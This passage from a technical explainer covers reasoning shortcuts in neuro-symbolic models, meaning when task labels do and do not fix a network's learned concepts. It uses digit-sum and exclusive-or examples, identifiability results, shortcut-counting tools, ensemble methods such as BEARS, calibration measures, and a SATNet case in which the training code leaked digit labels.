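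Adding the missing pairs to the training data would rule out subtraction, which gives the wrong answer on all of them. But it would not make the model read the digits, because the exclusive-or of the odd-or-even readings gives the right answer for all 100 pairs and is still much simpler than a table with an entry for every pair of digits.

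## When do task labels determine the concepts?

For a fixed rule, task labels determine the concepts if each label can arise from only one combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no concepts and two possible rules. The table lists the combinations that lead to each label, with c₁ written first.

| Label | Combinations under 2c₁ + c₂ | Combinations under "c₁ or c₂" |
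|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01, 10 and 11 |
| 2 | 10 | None |
| 3 | 11 | None |

Under the rule 2c₁ + c₂, a model that correctly predicts the label 2 must have output c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, because no other combination gives 2. Under the rule "c₁ or c₂", which has the same form as the driving rule, three combinations give the label 1, and the model can output any one of them in place of another without losing accuracy.

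Few real tasks meet this condition. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, and the rule would need a different label for each. The condition is also not enough to determine the concepts if the model learns its own rule. With the labels 0 to 3, the extractor has to distinguish the four combinations, but it can rearrange them in 4! = 24 ways, and the inference layer can learn a table to match. Only 8 of these arrangements have the intended semantics, so the other 16 are joint reasoning shortcuts.

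When several combinations of concept values share a label, a single example with that label can't determine the concepts. Several examples together sometimes can, because the same concept meanings have to fit all of their labels.

### Which combinations occur in training

Suppose a network learns to read images of single digits from only two kinds of pair: a 4 and a 5, labelled with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2, labelled with the sum 5. The correct reading fits these labels, but so does reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. In total, 60 readings fit, because the network can read 4 as any of the ten digits, which determines its reading of 5, and 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, which determines its reading of 2.

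Marconato and colleagues then add two kinds of pair, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, which together rule out all 59 wrong readings. The network now has to read 5 as 5, since no other digit gives 10 when added to itself. It must then read 4 as 4, because 4 + 5 = 9, and 3 as 3, because 5 + 3 = 8. That leaves 2 for the remaining digit.

Both additions are necessary. If only 5 + 3 = 8 is added, six ways of reading the digits still fit, because the network can raise its values for 5 and 2 by one and lower those for 4 and 3 by one without changing any sum. If only 5 + 5 = 10 is added, the values for 4 and 5 are fixed, but no sum connects them to 3 and 2, so six ways still fit.

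In the counting formula, every combination that occurs in training adds a condition that a concept map has to meet, so wider coverage can reduce the number of shortcuts but never increase it. The size of the reduction depends on which combinations are added. A thousand more images of a 4 next to a 5, for example, would rule out none of the 60 readings.

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues built a larger task with this kind of gap. The training data contained only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. All ten digits appeared, but no example paired an even digit with an odd one. Takemura and colleagues count 35 wrong readings that fit this task. One of them uses every digit exactly once, exchanging the even digits with the odd ones.

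### What a second task adds

Extra labels for the same images can also rule out wrong readings. For the two original pairs, a second label could record whether the first digit is larger. It would be "no" for 4 and 5 and "yes" for 3 and 2. This rules out the wrong reading above, which turned 3 into 1 and 2 into 4, since 1 is not larger than 4. But a network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 would still get every label right.

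In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues recommend the product as a better second label, and write that only the correct reading then gives both the right sum and the right product. This is a mistake. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20, and one that swaps 3 and 2 still gets 5 and 6. Two numbers with sum s and product p are the solutions of

$$t^2 - s\,t + p = 0$$

so the two labels determine which two digits are present, but not which image shows which. The comparison label breaks the tie.

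| Labels given for the two pairs | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum and which digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product and which digit is larger | 1 |

The swaps remain possible here because each digit occurs with only one partner. If the data also contained a 4 next to a 3, with the sum 7 and the product 12, then the sum and product would be enough to identify the digits. The 4 would have to be the digit that both pairs share, and this would determine the others.

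Marconato and colleagues proved the general result in 2023. Training on several tasks with the same true concepts is equivalent, when counting shortcuts, to training on one task that combines all their rules. A concept map counts only if it gives the right label under every rule, so adding a task never adds shortcuts. It removes some only if its labels distinguish combinations of concepts that the other tasks' labels do not.

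In a test with three kinds of digit pair, DeepProbLog and two other neuro-symbolic methods learned from labels for the sum, the product, or both. Their F1 score on the concepts, which penalises both missed and false detections, was about 0 out of 100 with sums alone, between 38 and 78 with products alone, and above 98 for all three methods with both. So sum and product labels can work well together in practice, even though they don't always determine the digits. The main obstacle is the extra labelling, since every example needs a label for each task. It may also be hard to find a second task that uses the same concepts and distinguishes the combinations that the first task doesn't.

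### Reading each object separately

The digit examples above assume that the network reads one image at a time, which rules out many concept maps. For the exclusive-or of two bits, 16 maps fit the task labels if one network reads both bits together, and 15 of them are unintended. If the bits are in separate images and the same network reads each image on its own, it has only four ways to read a bit.

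| How the network reads a bit | Reading of 0 | Reading of 1 | Are all four answers right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Flips it | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | No, it reads 01 as 00 |
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | No, it reads 01 as 11 |

The number of shortcuts falls from 15 to 1. Flipping remains because exclusive-or depends only on whether the two bits differ. More data cannot remove it, since the table already covers every combination. If the model also learns its rule, flipping is a harmless renaming, and none of the 160 joint reasoning shortcuts counted earlier remains.

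With three bits, even flipping every bit fails to fit the labels, because it reverses the answer. This is consistent with an experiment by Marconato and colleagues, who trained three neuro-symbolic methods on the exclusive-or of three bits and on digit addition, with every combination in the training data. They kept only models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, 30 for each method and task. Between 83% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut when the network read all the inputs together, but none had when it read them separately.

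Reading digits separately doesn't make up for gaps in the data, however. In the task with only even or only odd pairs, the 35 wrong readings all come from a network that reads one digit at a time. The method also requires inputs that divide into objects. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest first splitting an image with an object detector, which can separate a pedestrian from a traffic light but not an object's colour from its shape.

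### From zero shortcuts to correct concepts

The counts so far cover only deterministic maps, which always send the same true concepts to the same learned ones. A model can also output probabilities, so a count of zero doesn't by itself show that its concepts are right. In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues proved that zero is enough under three assumptions:

- The image fully determines its true concepts.
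- The correct rule gives exactly one answer for each combination of concepts.
- The inference layer is "peaked", as defined below.

If these conditions hold and the task has no deterministic joint reasoning shortcuts, then every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics. The concepts and the rule are then identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to reordering and renaming.

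To define "peaked", take two concept combinations c and c′ that lead to different answers. Let p<sub>λ</sub> be the concept prediction that gives c the probability λ and c′ the probability 1 − λ, and let ω<sub>y</sub> be the probability that the inference layer then gives to the answer y. The layer is peaked if, for every such pair and every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$\max_y\, \omega_y(p_\lambda) \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y\, \omega_y(c),\ \max_y\, \omega_y(c')\Big)$$

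In other words, a model that splits its probability between the two combinations gives its most likely answer a lower probability than it could by choosing one of them. (The 2025 paper prints "≤" here, but the argument only works with the strict inequality that appears in the 2026 overview.) DeepProbLog meets this condition. If it splits its probability evenly between the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), it gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, which lowers the likelihood whichever sum is correct.

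An inference layer that outputs "stop" with certainty whenever the probability of a red light exceeds 0.3 isn't peaked. With this layer, an extractor could assign every red light a probability of 0.5 and still get a perfect score. Counting deterministic maps would miss this solution because the extractor's output isn't deterministic.

The theorem requires that there be no joint shortcuts, which is a demanding condition. A model with two or more concepts that can learn any extractor and any rule always has joint shortcuts. Its extractor can scramble the combinations of concept values in a way that mixes the concepts, and its inference layer can undo the scrambling before applying the correct rule. The 16 joint shortcuts for the labels 0 to 3 work this way. To eliminate joint shortcuts, a developer has to restrict the model, for example by making it process each object separately, or add another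 source of information about the concepts.

Marconato and colleagues state a matching result for models with a fixed rule. If the task has no deterministic reasoning shortcuts and the same three assumptions hold, every model that fits perfectly recovers the true concepts exactly, without reordering or renaming them.

### How wrong the concepts can be

Identifiability concerns a perfect fit to unlimited data. The overview restates two other results on how large the concept error can be when the label error is small.

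Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, start from a quantity they call knowledge complexity. For each label, count the concept combinations that do not lead to it, and then average over the labels in the data:

$$\mathrm{KC} = \sum_y p(y)\,\big|\{c : c \text{ does not lead to } y\}\big|$$

Of the driving rule's four combinations, one doesn't lead to "stop" and three don't lead to "go". If half the images have each label, the complexity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The highest useful value is 3, one less than the number of combinations, and a rule reaches it only if every label in the data has a single possible explanation.

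They proved that below this maximum, some extractor has no label error but an unbounded concept error. "Unbounded" sounds more alarming than it should, because the theorem measures concept error by −log p(g | x), where p(g | x) is the probability that the model gives to the true concepts of an image. This error grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so even the swapped extractor from the driving example has an infinite error if it is fully confident. The theorem also assumes that the extractor can learn any function, and it shows only that a bad solution exists, not that training will find it.

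Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, obtained a more encouraging result for a restricted model. Their inputs consist of k objects, and one shared extractor reads each object on its own. The rule is known. They call it k-unambiguous if inputs made of k identical concept values always have different labels when the values differ:

$$\beta(c,\dots,c) \neq \beta(c',\dots,c') \quad \text{whenever } c \neq c'$$

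Addition passes, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. The exclusive-or of two bits fails, since 00 and 11 both give 0, and this is the gap through which the flipped reading survives. If a rule passes, the share of misread concepts R<sub>C</sub> is at most of the order of the k-th root of the share of wrong labels R<sub>Y</sub>:

$$R_C \le O\big(R_Y^{1/k}\big) \quad \text{as } R_Y \to 0$$

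One can see why by considering pairs of digits drawn independently. Suppose that the first image shows a 3 that the network misreads as an 8 in a share q of all cases. The same then happens to both images at once in a share q² of cases, and the network answers 16 instead of 6. There are 90 ways to mistake one digit for another, and adding them up gives

$$R_Y \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{90} q_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{90}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{90} q_i\Big)^2 = \frac{R_C^2}{90}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_C \le \sqrt{90\,R_Y}$$

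This argument requires enough training pairs in which both digits are the same, such as the 5 + 5 that fixed the value of 5 in the larger example. Marconato and colleagues claim the result holds for any training distribution, which is too broad. Given only the pairs 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a network can misread all four digits and still get both sums right, even though the rule behind the pairs is unambiguous.

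The guarantee is also weak at realistic error rates. The simple bound above allows a network that gets one sum in 10,000 wrong to misread more than 9% of the digits, and at one wrong sum in 100 it guarantees almost nothing. These are worst cases, and a typical network may do much better.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how many examples are enough. To keep the concept error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to fit

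$$m \;\ge\; C_0\,\frac{\eta_1}{\varepsilon^k}\Big(\eta_2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon^k} + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + \eta_3\Big)$$

examples without a label error. C₀ is a universal constant, and the η terms depend on k, the number of labels and the flexibility of the extractor, which has to be finite in a precise sense. Some extractor in the chosen family must also be able to get every label right. Halving ε multiplies the requirement by about four for pairs of objects and by about 32 for groups of five.

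### How realistic the assumptions are

Digit addition satisfies nearly all of these assumptions, which is one reason it is so common in this research. The digits are legible, the rule is exact, and the images can be split into individual digits. Marconato and colleagues argue that BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images labeled with the right driving action, also satisfies the assumptions that images determine concepts and concepts determine answers. That seems generous, because pedestrians can be hidden from view and many good reasons to stop aren't among the dataset's 21 concepts.

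Ordinary concept bottleneck models are further from the theory. Their concept lists often leave out something that affects the answer, so even the true concepts don't determine the label. Their inputs are usually single photographs that one network processes as a whole. A developer without concept annotations may also not know which combinations of concepts occur in the training data, and the counts depend on those combinations. The theorems therefore rarely certify a real application. They are most useful for finding out why a task is ambiguous and for ruling out tasks that can't work.

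### Checking a task before training

The question can also be treated as a puzzle in which the unknowns are the meanings of the network's outputs and the training examples are the clues. The task labels determine the concepts if the puzzle has exactly one solution. According to Marconato and colleagues, He and Li proved in 2025 that a task is learnable if and only if such a puzzle has a unique solution, and that otherwise the disagreement among the solutions controls the concept error that remains with unlimited data.

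Takemura and colleagues studied these puzzles as constraint satisfaction problems, mostly under the assumption that each output has a different meaning. They first looked for a simple test. If swapping two meanings in a valid solution gives another valid solution, the concepts are clearly not determined. A task without shortcuts must therefore pass this swap test. But passing isn't enough, as an example with three outputs shows. Their meanings are 0, 1 and 2, and the clues are that each output is one more than the previous one, where counting starts again at 0 after 2. Three solutions fit:

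| | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rotated once | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rotated twice | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping any two values breaks a clue, so the task passes the test. It still has two shortcuts, because rotating all three values in either direction preserves every clue.

Takemura and colleagues prove that the decision problem is coNP-complete by turning an arbitrary logical formula into a task in which each shortcut corresponds to one way of making the formula true. The task is free of shortcuts exactly when the formula can never be true, and checking that is a standard hard problem. Counting the shortcuts means counting the ways to make the formula true, so the counting problem is #P-complete and at least as hard as the decision problem. The difficulty lies in showing that there are no shortcuts, since a single shortcut is easy to verify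 once found.

These results describe the worst case, but two kinds of software handle many smaller tasks. One is countrss, the counting program from Bortolotti and colleagues' 2024 benchmarks. It describes each concept map as a grid of zeros and ones, writes the conditions on the grid as a logical formula, and passes the formula to an approximate counter, whose result is close to the exact count with high probability. It considers only maps in which each learned concept depends on a single true one, which keeps the formula manageable but lowers the count. For the driving rule it finds one shortcut, the swapped extractor, while the general formula gives 26. The merged extractor is excluded because its "red light" unit depends on both pedestrians and red lights. A low count from countrss is therefore reassuring only if the model's architecture keeps the concepts separate.

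Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for any solution other than the intended one. If the search finishes without finding one, this proves that the task has no shortcuts of the kind the program searched for. On eight benchmark tasks, each search took about half a second or less, but the program stopped after 10,000 solutions, a limit it reached on both driving tasks. For these they used only eight hand-made examples, and a full training set might leave fewer solutions.

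The assumption that every output has a different meaning limits where a certificate applies. In one benchmark, the clues are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and each digit can be read as any number from 0 to 4. If each digit must have a different reading, only the correct solution fits. Otherwise two more fit, including one that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. An ordinary network can give two digits the same reading, so a certificate that relies on the assumption doesn't apply to it.

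### Symmetries among the solutions

The rotation in the three-output example is a symmetry, a relabelling that turns every valid solution into another valid one. Takemura and colleagues use symmetries to explain where shortcuts come from and how much information would remove them. In that example, knowing the meaning of one output is enough to rule out the rotation. In their earlier example, where 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, the two sums share no digits, so one digit from each must be known to determine the rest. A task without symmetries can still have several solutions that no relabelling connects, and Takemura and colleagues leave open which conditions would guarantee a single solution.

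Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that their definition of symmetry applies one relabelling to all outputs, and so requires every concept to have the same set of values. Half of their own benchmarks don't meet this requirement. In CLE4EVR, for example, each scene contains two objects, whose colour, shape, material and size each have two or three possible values. Xu found that if the lists of values are padded to the same length, symmetries fail to explain 90.91% of the pairs of solutions, and the details of this result depend on the order in which a file lists the attributes. If each concept has its own relabelling, the unexplained share is 0%. This means that relabelling can turn any solution into any other, but the task may still have shortcuts.

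According to Xu, relabelling connects all the solutions for yes-or-no concepts if and only if they are the complete set of solutions to some system of exclusive-or equations. The combinations 01 and 10, which give 1 under exclusive-or, meet this condition, and flipping both bits turns one into the other. The number of solutions to a system of exclusive-or equations is always a power of two, so the three combinations that lead to "stop" in the driving example can't meet the condition. A symmetry analysis of this kind would therefore not account for the confusion between them.

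Xu also trained models on digit arithmetic and found 94 cases in which a model misread a digit but still gave the right answer. In all of them, the correct product was 0. If one digit is 0, the model can misread the other without changing the answer, since 0 × 5 and 0 × 8 are both 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 had this role instead of 0, all the cases involved a 7. These were misreadings of individual images, though, and random mistakes could explain most of them. At the models' usual error rates, such mistakes would produce about 6.2 cases per training run where the product is 0, compared with the 9.4 that Xu observed.

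## How can one tell that a concept has the wrong meaning?

In one benchmark mentioned earlier, a model trains on four sums of handwritten digits: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If the model is allowed to read two different digits as the same number, three readings fit all four sums.

| Digit in the image | Correct reading | Reading that takes 2 for 3 | Reading that takes 2 for 4 |
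|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) trained DeepProbLog on this task ten times. On new images of the same pairs, it got 98% of the sums right but only 43% of the digits. Either wrong reading would produce almost exactly this result. Counting both orders, the data contain seven pairs, and 6 of their 14 digits are a 0 or a 1. If the pairs are equally common, a model that reads only the 0s and 1s correctly gets 6/14, or 42.9%, of the digits right.

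Accuracy on the sums can't reveal the problem, because all three readings give the same sums. The model's confidence in its answers doesn't help either, because high confidence in the sums is justified. Testing on pairs that were missing from training does reveal it. DeepProbLog got only 6% of those sums right, and 1 + 1 is the only one of the 18 new pairs for which either wrong reading gives the correct sum. But a developer who had labelled examples of the missing pairs would normally train on them, and a low score on those pairs doesn't show which concept is wrong.

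### Comparing concepts with annotations

The most direct test is to run the model on images whose true concept values are known and build a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model predicts each value for each true value. Here is the matrix for the reading that maps 2 to 3, using ten examples of each of the seven pairs.

| True digit | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Read as 3 | Read as 4 |
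|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Concept accuracy is the share of images on the diagonal, here 60 of 140. The matrix also shows that the errors are systematic, since the network reads every 2 as a 3. If it only had trouble with handwriting, its mistakes would be scattered.

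Accuracy can mislead when a concept is rare. If 5% of images show a pedestrian, a "pedestrian" unit that never responds is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which is computed from true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The unit that never responds has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. In the digit example, the digits 0 and 1 each have an F1 of 1 and the other three digits each have an F1 of 0, so the average is 0.4.

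Another score measures concept collapse, the merging of several true values into one learned value. If the matrix has m columns and p of them contain at least one image, then

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

In the matrix above, the model never predicts 4, so p = 4, m = 5 and the collapse is 0.2. The formula is sensitive to noise, because a single image misclassified as 4 would lower the score to 0.

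Collapse also fails to detect a clean swap. A network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 has an accuracy of 0%, but its collapse is 0, the same as a perfect network's, because it uses both columns. Renaming the learned values only reorders the columns, so it doesn't change collapse. This makes collapse useful for models whose concepts have no names yet, where accuracy means little until someone names them.

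All these scores depend on which images have annotations. If pedestrians and red lights always appear together in the annotated images, an extractor that swaps them gets a perfect score. A concept can also match its annotations while responding to the wrong part of the image or carrying extra information. Detecting either problem requires other tests.

### Naming concepts after training

A researcher has to name unnamed concepts before scoring them, usually with the matching step described earlier. For this step, the Hungarian algorithm takes a table of the absolute correlation between each unit and each true concept, and finds the best overall pairing without trying every possible pairing, which would be impossible for the 112 bird attributes.

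In the earlier exclusive-or model, the first unit outputs the answer and the second outputs the first bit. If all four combinations of bits are equally common, the correlations are as follows.

| | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|
| First unit (outputs the answer) | 0 | 0 |
| Second unit (outputs the first bit) | 1 | 0 |

The best total is 1, so the algorithm names the second unit "first bit" and the first unit "second bit". The only sign that the name "second bit" is wrong is the zero correlation behind it.

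As Bortolotti and colleagues point out, exact matching depends on the extractor already meeting its part of the intended semantics.

Matching values within a concept can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the digit matrix above came from a model that had learned its own rule. The best renaming calls its 3 a "2" and its 2 a "3", which raises the accuracy from 43% to 86%. But the model gives every 4 the same value as a 2, and no renaming can separate them. Choosing the names on one set of annotated images and scoring them on another is also safer, because the algorithm will fit chance correlations in a small sample.

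The learned inference layer needs its own score even when the concept score is high, because a model can have accurate concepts without having recovered the correct rule, as Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 overview. The definition of intended semantics suggests translating each combination of true concepts into the model's own values, feeding these directly to the inference layer, and comparing its answers with those of the correct rule. The test has to include combinations that never occurred in training. For example, the model that learned to subtract its odd-or-even readings fits its training data perfectly but gives the right answer for only three of the four combinations, a score of 75%. If the names are wrong, however, a low score may reflect the translation rather than the rule.

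### Comparing several models

Without any annotations, a developer can train several models and compare their concepts. If two models fit the labels perfectly under the same rule but disagree about a concept, the labels don't determine that concept. In the example with four sums, models that fit the data must agree on 0 and 1 but can disagree on 2, 3 and 4. If the rule is learned, the developer first has to match the models' concepts to each other, because a harmless reordering would otherwise look like disagreement.

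Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, turned this idea into a training method for models with a fixed rule. BEARS does not try to correct the concepts. It aims to make a model unsure of the ambiguous ones while keeping its answers accurate, and it works as follows:

1. Train one concept extractor on the task labels in the usual way.
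2. Train another on the same labels, with a reward for predicting different concepts from those already trained.
3. Repeat until there are enough extractors. The experiments used 5 for most tasks and 20 for driving.
4. Average the extractors' concept probabilities, giving each extractor equal weight.

When training extractor number t, BEARS maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x) \;+\; \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Big) \;+\; \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(c \mid x)\big)$$

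The first term rewards correct answers. The second measures how far the new extractor's concept probabilities are from the group average. It is at most log t, because the average includes the new extractor, and it reaches this maximum when the new extractor shares no predictions with the others. The last term, the entropy H, rewards uncertain predictions. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the last two terms, and γ₂ was 0 for the digit tasks.

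If the group contained all three readings of the four sums, the average would assign the value 0 to a 0 with certainty, but it would assign the values 2, 3 and 4 to a 2 with probability 1/3 each. The answers would still be right because every extractor's answers are right.

### How well BEARS works

To test whether a model's confidence is justified, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues used the expected calibration error. They sorted the predictions into groups B<sub>ℓ</sub> of similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

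$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{|B_\ell|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_\ell) - \mathrm{conf}(B_\ell)\,\big|$$

Here n is the total number of predictions. A score of 0 means the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The table gives the scores for DeepProbLog's concepts on the four-sum task and on real dashcam images.

| Model | Digits, pairs from training | Digits, new pairs | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
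| Single model | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The single model was very confident in its wrong concepts. Its calibration error for the sums was only 0.02, which confirms that confidence in the answers does not show whether the concepts are right. The differences between methods are more informative than the exact values, because a fully confident model that reads 43% of the digits correctly should have a calibration error of 0.57, not 0.69.

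BEARS clearly reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. One possible reason is that the members of a group can disagree and still all be wrong. If the group contained only the two wrong readings, it would split its probability for a 2 between 3 and 4 and give the correct value none. High uncertainty is therefore a reason to distrust a concept, but the alternatives the group offers may all be wrong.

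The method also needs careful tuning. Marconato and colleagues found that the extractors tended to converge on a single shortcut when the rewards for diversity were too weak, and could fit the labels poorly when the rewards were too strong. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* reports a clear case of the second problem. The model's input was a single digit from 0 to 5, and the labels distinguished only three groups, {0}, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. BEARS reduced the calibration error on the ambiguous digits from 0.59 to 0.10. With a stronger reward for diversity, the error was 0.19 and label accuracy fell from almost 100% to 68%.

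The same work proposes a method that needs less computation when the ambiguity is already known. It averages a single model's predictions over every relabelling that leaves the answer unchanged, such as exchanging 1 and 2. This lowered the error to 0.01 without affecting label accuracy. But the method was given the interchangeable digits in advance, so the result shows how useful that knowledge is without showing that a model can discover it.

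### Choosing which concepts to annotate

Uncertainty about concepts can also show where annotations would help most. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with artificial images of coloured shapes. Each example had three figures of three objects, and the model had to decide whether the third figure followed the same pattern as the other two, such as "all objects have the same colour". These patterns depend only on which objects match, so a model can swap red and blue, or colour and shape, without changing its answers.

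The researchers first annotated ten red squares, which was enough for the model to learn the task through a shortcut. They then repeatedly chose ten more objects and revealed the colour and shape of each. When they chose the objects on which BEARS was most uncertain, concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 annotations. When they chose at random, it levelled off at about 75%. Choosing by the uncertainty of a single DeepProbLog model was no better than choosing at random, presumably because the model was confident even where it was wrong.

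This test was favourable because the researchers had cut out the objects in advance and every annotation was guaranteed to be correct. Still, it shows that a developer can use a small number of annotations more effectively if the model's uncertainty reflects the ambiguity.

### Why a single model is usually overconfident

Most neuro-symbolic predictors treat concepts as independent given the image, which makes the probabilities much easier to compute. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini et al., 2025) shows why this assumption prevents them from expressing most ambiguities.

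Their example is the exclusive-or of two handwritten bits, where one network reads each bit separately and the only shortcut is to flip both bits, reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. In all 20 training runs the network learned to give the right answers, but in 11 of them it learned to read the bits flipped.

Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1. A model that represented the ambiguity would give the pairs 01 and 10 a probability of 1/2 each. An independent model with the same probabilities for each digit spreads its probability over all four pairs, as in the earlier example of an image with only a pedestrian. Half of that probability falls on 00 and 11, which lead to the wrong answer.

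No other choice of probabilities avoids this. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1. The model gives the correct answer the probability

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)b$$

This equals 1 only if a = 1 and b = 0, or a = 0 and b = 1. To predict the answer with full confidence, the model must use one of the two readings.

Van Krieken and colleagues proved that an independent model can spread probability over several concept assignments without risking wrong answers only if those assignments fix some concepts and include every combination of the rest. In the driving example, a model that is certain of a red light can be uncertain about a pedestrian, because the answer is "stop" either way. It can't put all its probability on exactly one of the two being present while leaving open which one.

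BEARS avoids the restriction by averaging the predictions of several extractors. If one extractor predicts 01 and another predicts 10, their average gives each pair a probability of 1/2, even though each extractor treats the bits as independent.

A single network can also predict the probability of each pair directly. This lets it express uncertainty, but training won't necessarily make it do so. With the ordinary loss, its concept calibration error on the exclusive-or task was still 45%, compared with 55% for the independent model. The error fell to 7% only with a different loss, which pushed the network to spread its probability evenly over all pairs consistent with the label.

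This flexibility can be harmful when the task isn't ambiguous. In another two-bit task, the labels determined the digits for a network that processed each image separately. This independent model classified more than 99% of the digits correctly, but the network that predicted whole pairs classified only 69% to 76% correctly, depending on the loss. Nothing in its design made it apply what it had learned about a digit in one pair to the same digit in another.

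### Predicting concepts one at a time

NeSyDM, the method introduced in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, lets a single model express dependencies between concepts by predicting them in stages. It starts with every concept masked, meaning its value is unknown. At each step, the network takes the image and the concepts already revealed as input, predicts the masked concepts, and reveals some of them.

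In the exclusive-or example, the model might first reveal the left bit, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. It can then predict with certainty that the right bit has the opposite value. Over many runs, it produces 01 and 10 equally often and never 00 or 11. Within each step, the model still treats the masked concepts as independent, so it can reuse fast existing methods for computing probabilities. If it revealed both bits in the same step, it would choose them independently and could not produce 01 and 10 equally often without also producing 00 and 11. To answer a question, the model generates several sets of concepts, applies the rule to each and takes the most common answer.

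Without concept annotations, the model trains on sets of concepts that it generates to fit the label. The loss has one part for restoring masked concepts, one for getting the right answer from partly masked concepts, and one that rewards the model for covering many sets that fit. The third part is too hard to compute exactly, and the results depend heavily on how it is approximated. On the four-sum task, the concept calibration error was 5% with one approximation and 38% with the other. It was 37% for BEARS and 69% for a single DeepProbLog model.

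The better version also read 71% of the digits correctly, compared with 43% for BEARS. The labels contain nothing that favours the correct reading, so this gain must come from how the network happens to learn, and it may not carry over to other tasks. On real driving images, van Krieken and colleagues report results only for the simpler version, which did slightly worse than BEARS, with a calibration error of 19% against 16%. NeSyDM also failed on 2 of 20 runs in the homotopy work's tests on a task based on exclusive-or.

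### When all the models agree

Agreement between models doesn't prove that a concept is right. If each run on the exclusive-or task has an even chance of learning the flipped reading, five runs will all agree about one time in 16, and in half of those cases they will all be wrong. Training more models makes this less likely, but only if training doesn't favour a particular wrong solution.

The four-sum task suggests that training sometimes favors wrong readings over the correct one. The ten DeepProbLog runs had almost identical concept accuracies, all close to the 42.9% that either wrong reading produces, so apparently none of them learned the correct reading. If all three readings were equally likely, ten runs would all miss the correct one less than 2% of the time. The ordinary ensemble in the BEARS tests was also nearly as overconfident as a single model, as one would expect if most of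 its members had learned the same wrong reading. A developer who saw only that the models agreed would have no reason to suspect the concepts. To rule out a shared error, the developer needs annotations or a proof that the task has only one solution for the model in use.

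## Do trained models learn the wrong concepts in practice?

A trained model may not learn a shortcut even if the shortcut fits the labels. To test whether models learn shortcuts, researchers choose tasks whose true concepts they know, withhold those concepts during training, and then compare the learned concepts with the true ones.

### An early case: Sudoku puzzles made of images

SATNet, a neural-network layer published in 2019, learns logical rules from examples. Its creators combined it with an image-recognition network that classified each of the 81 cells of a Sudoku grid as a digit or a blank, and SATNet learned to fill in the blanks. They reported that the combined model solved 63.2% of new puzzles after training on 9,000 examples, apparently without labels showing which digit each image contained.

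*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2020) found that the training code had supplied the digit labels after all. The loss compared the model's output with the solution in every cell, including the 36 or so cells already filled in. SATNet passes those cells through unchanged, so for them the loss compared the network's prediction for each image with the true digit. Each puzzle therefore provided about 36 concept annotations.

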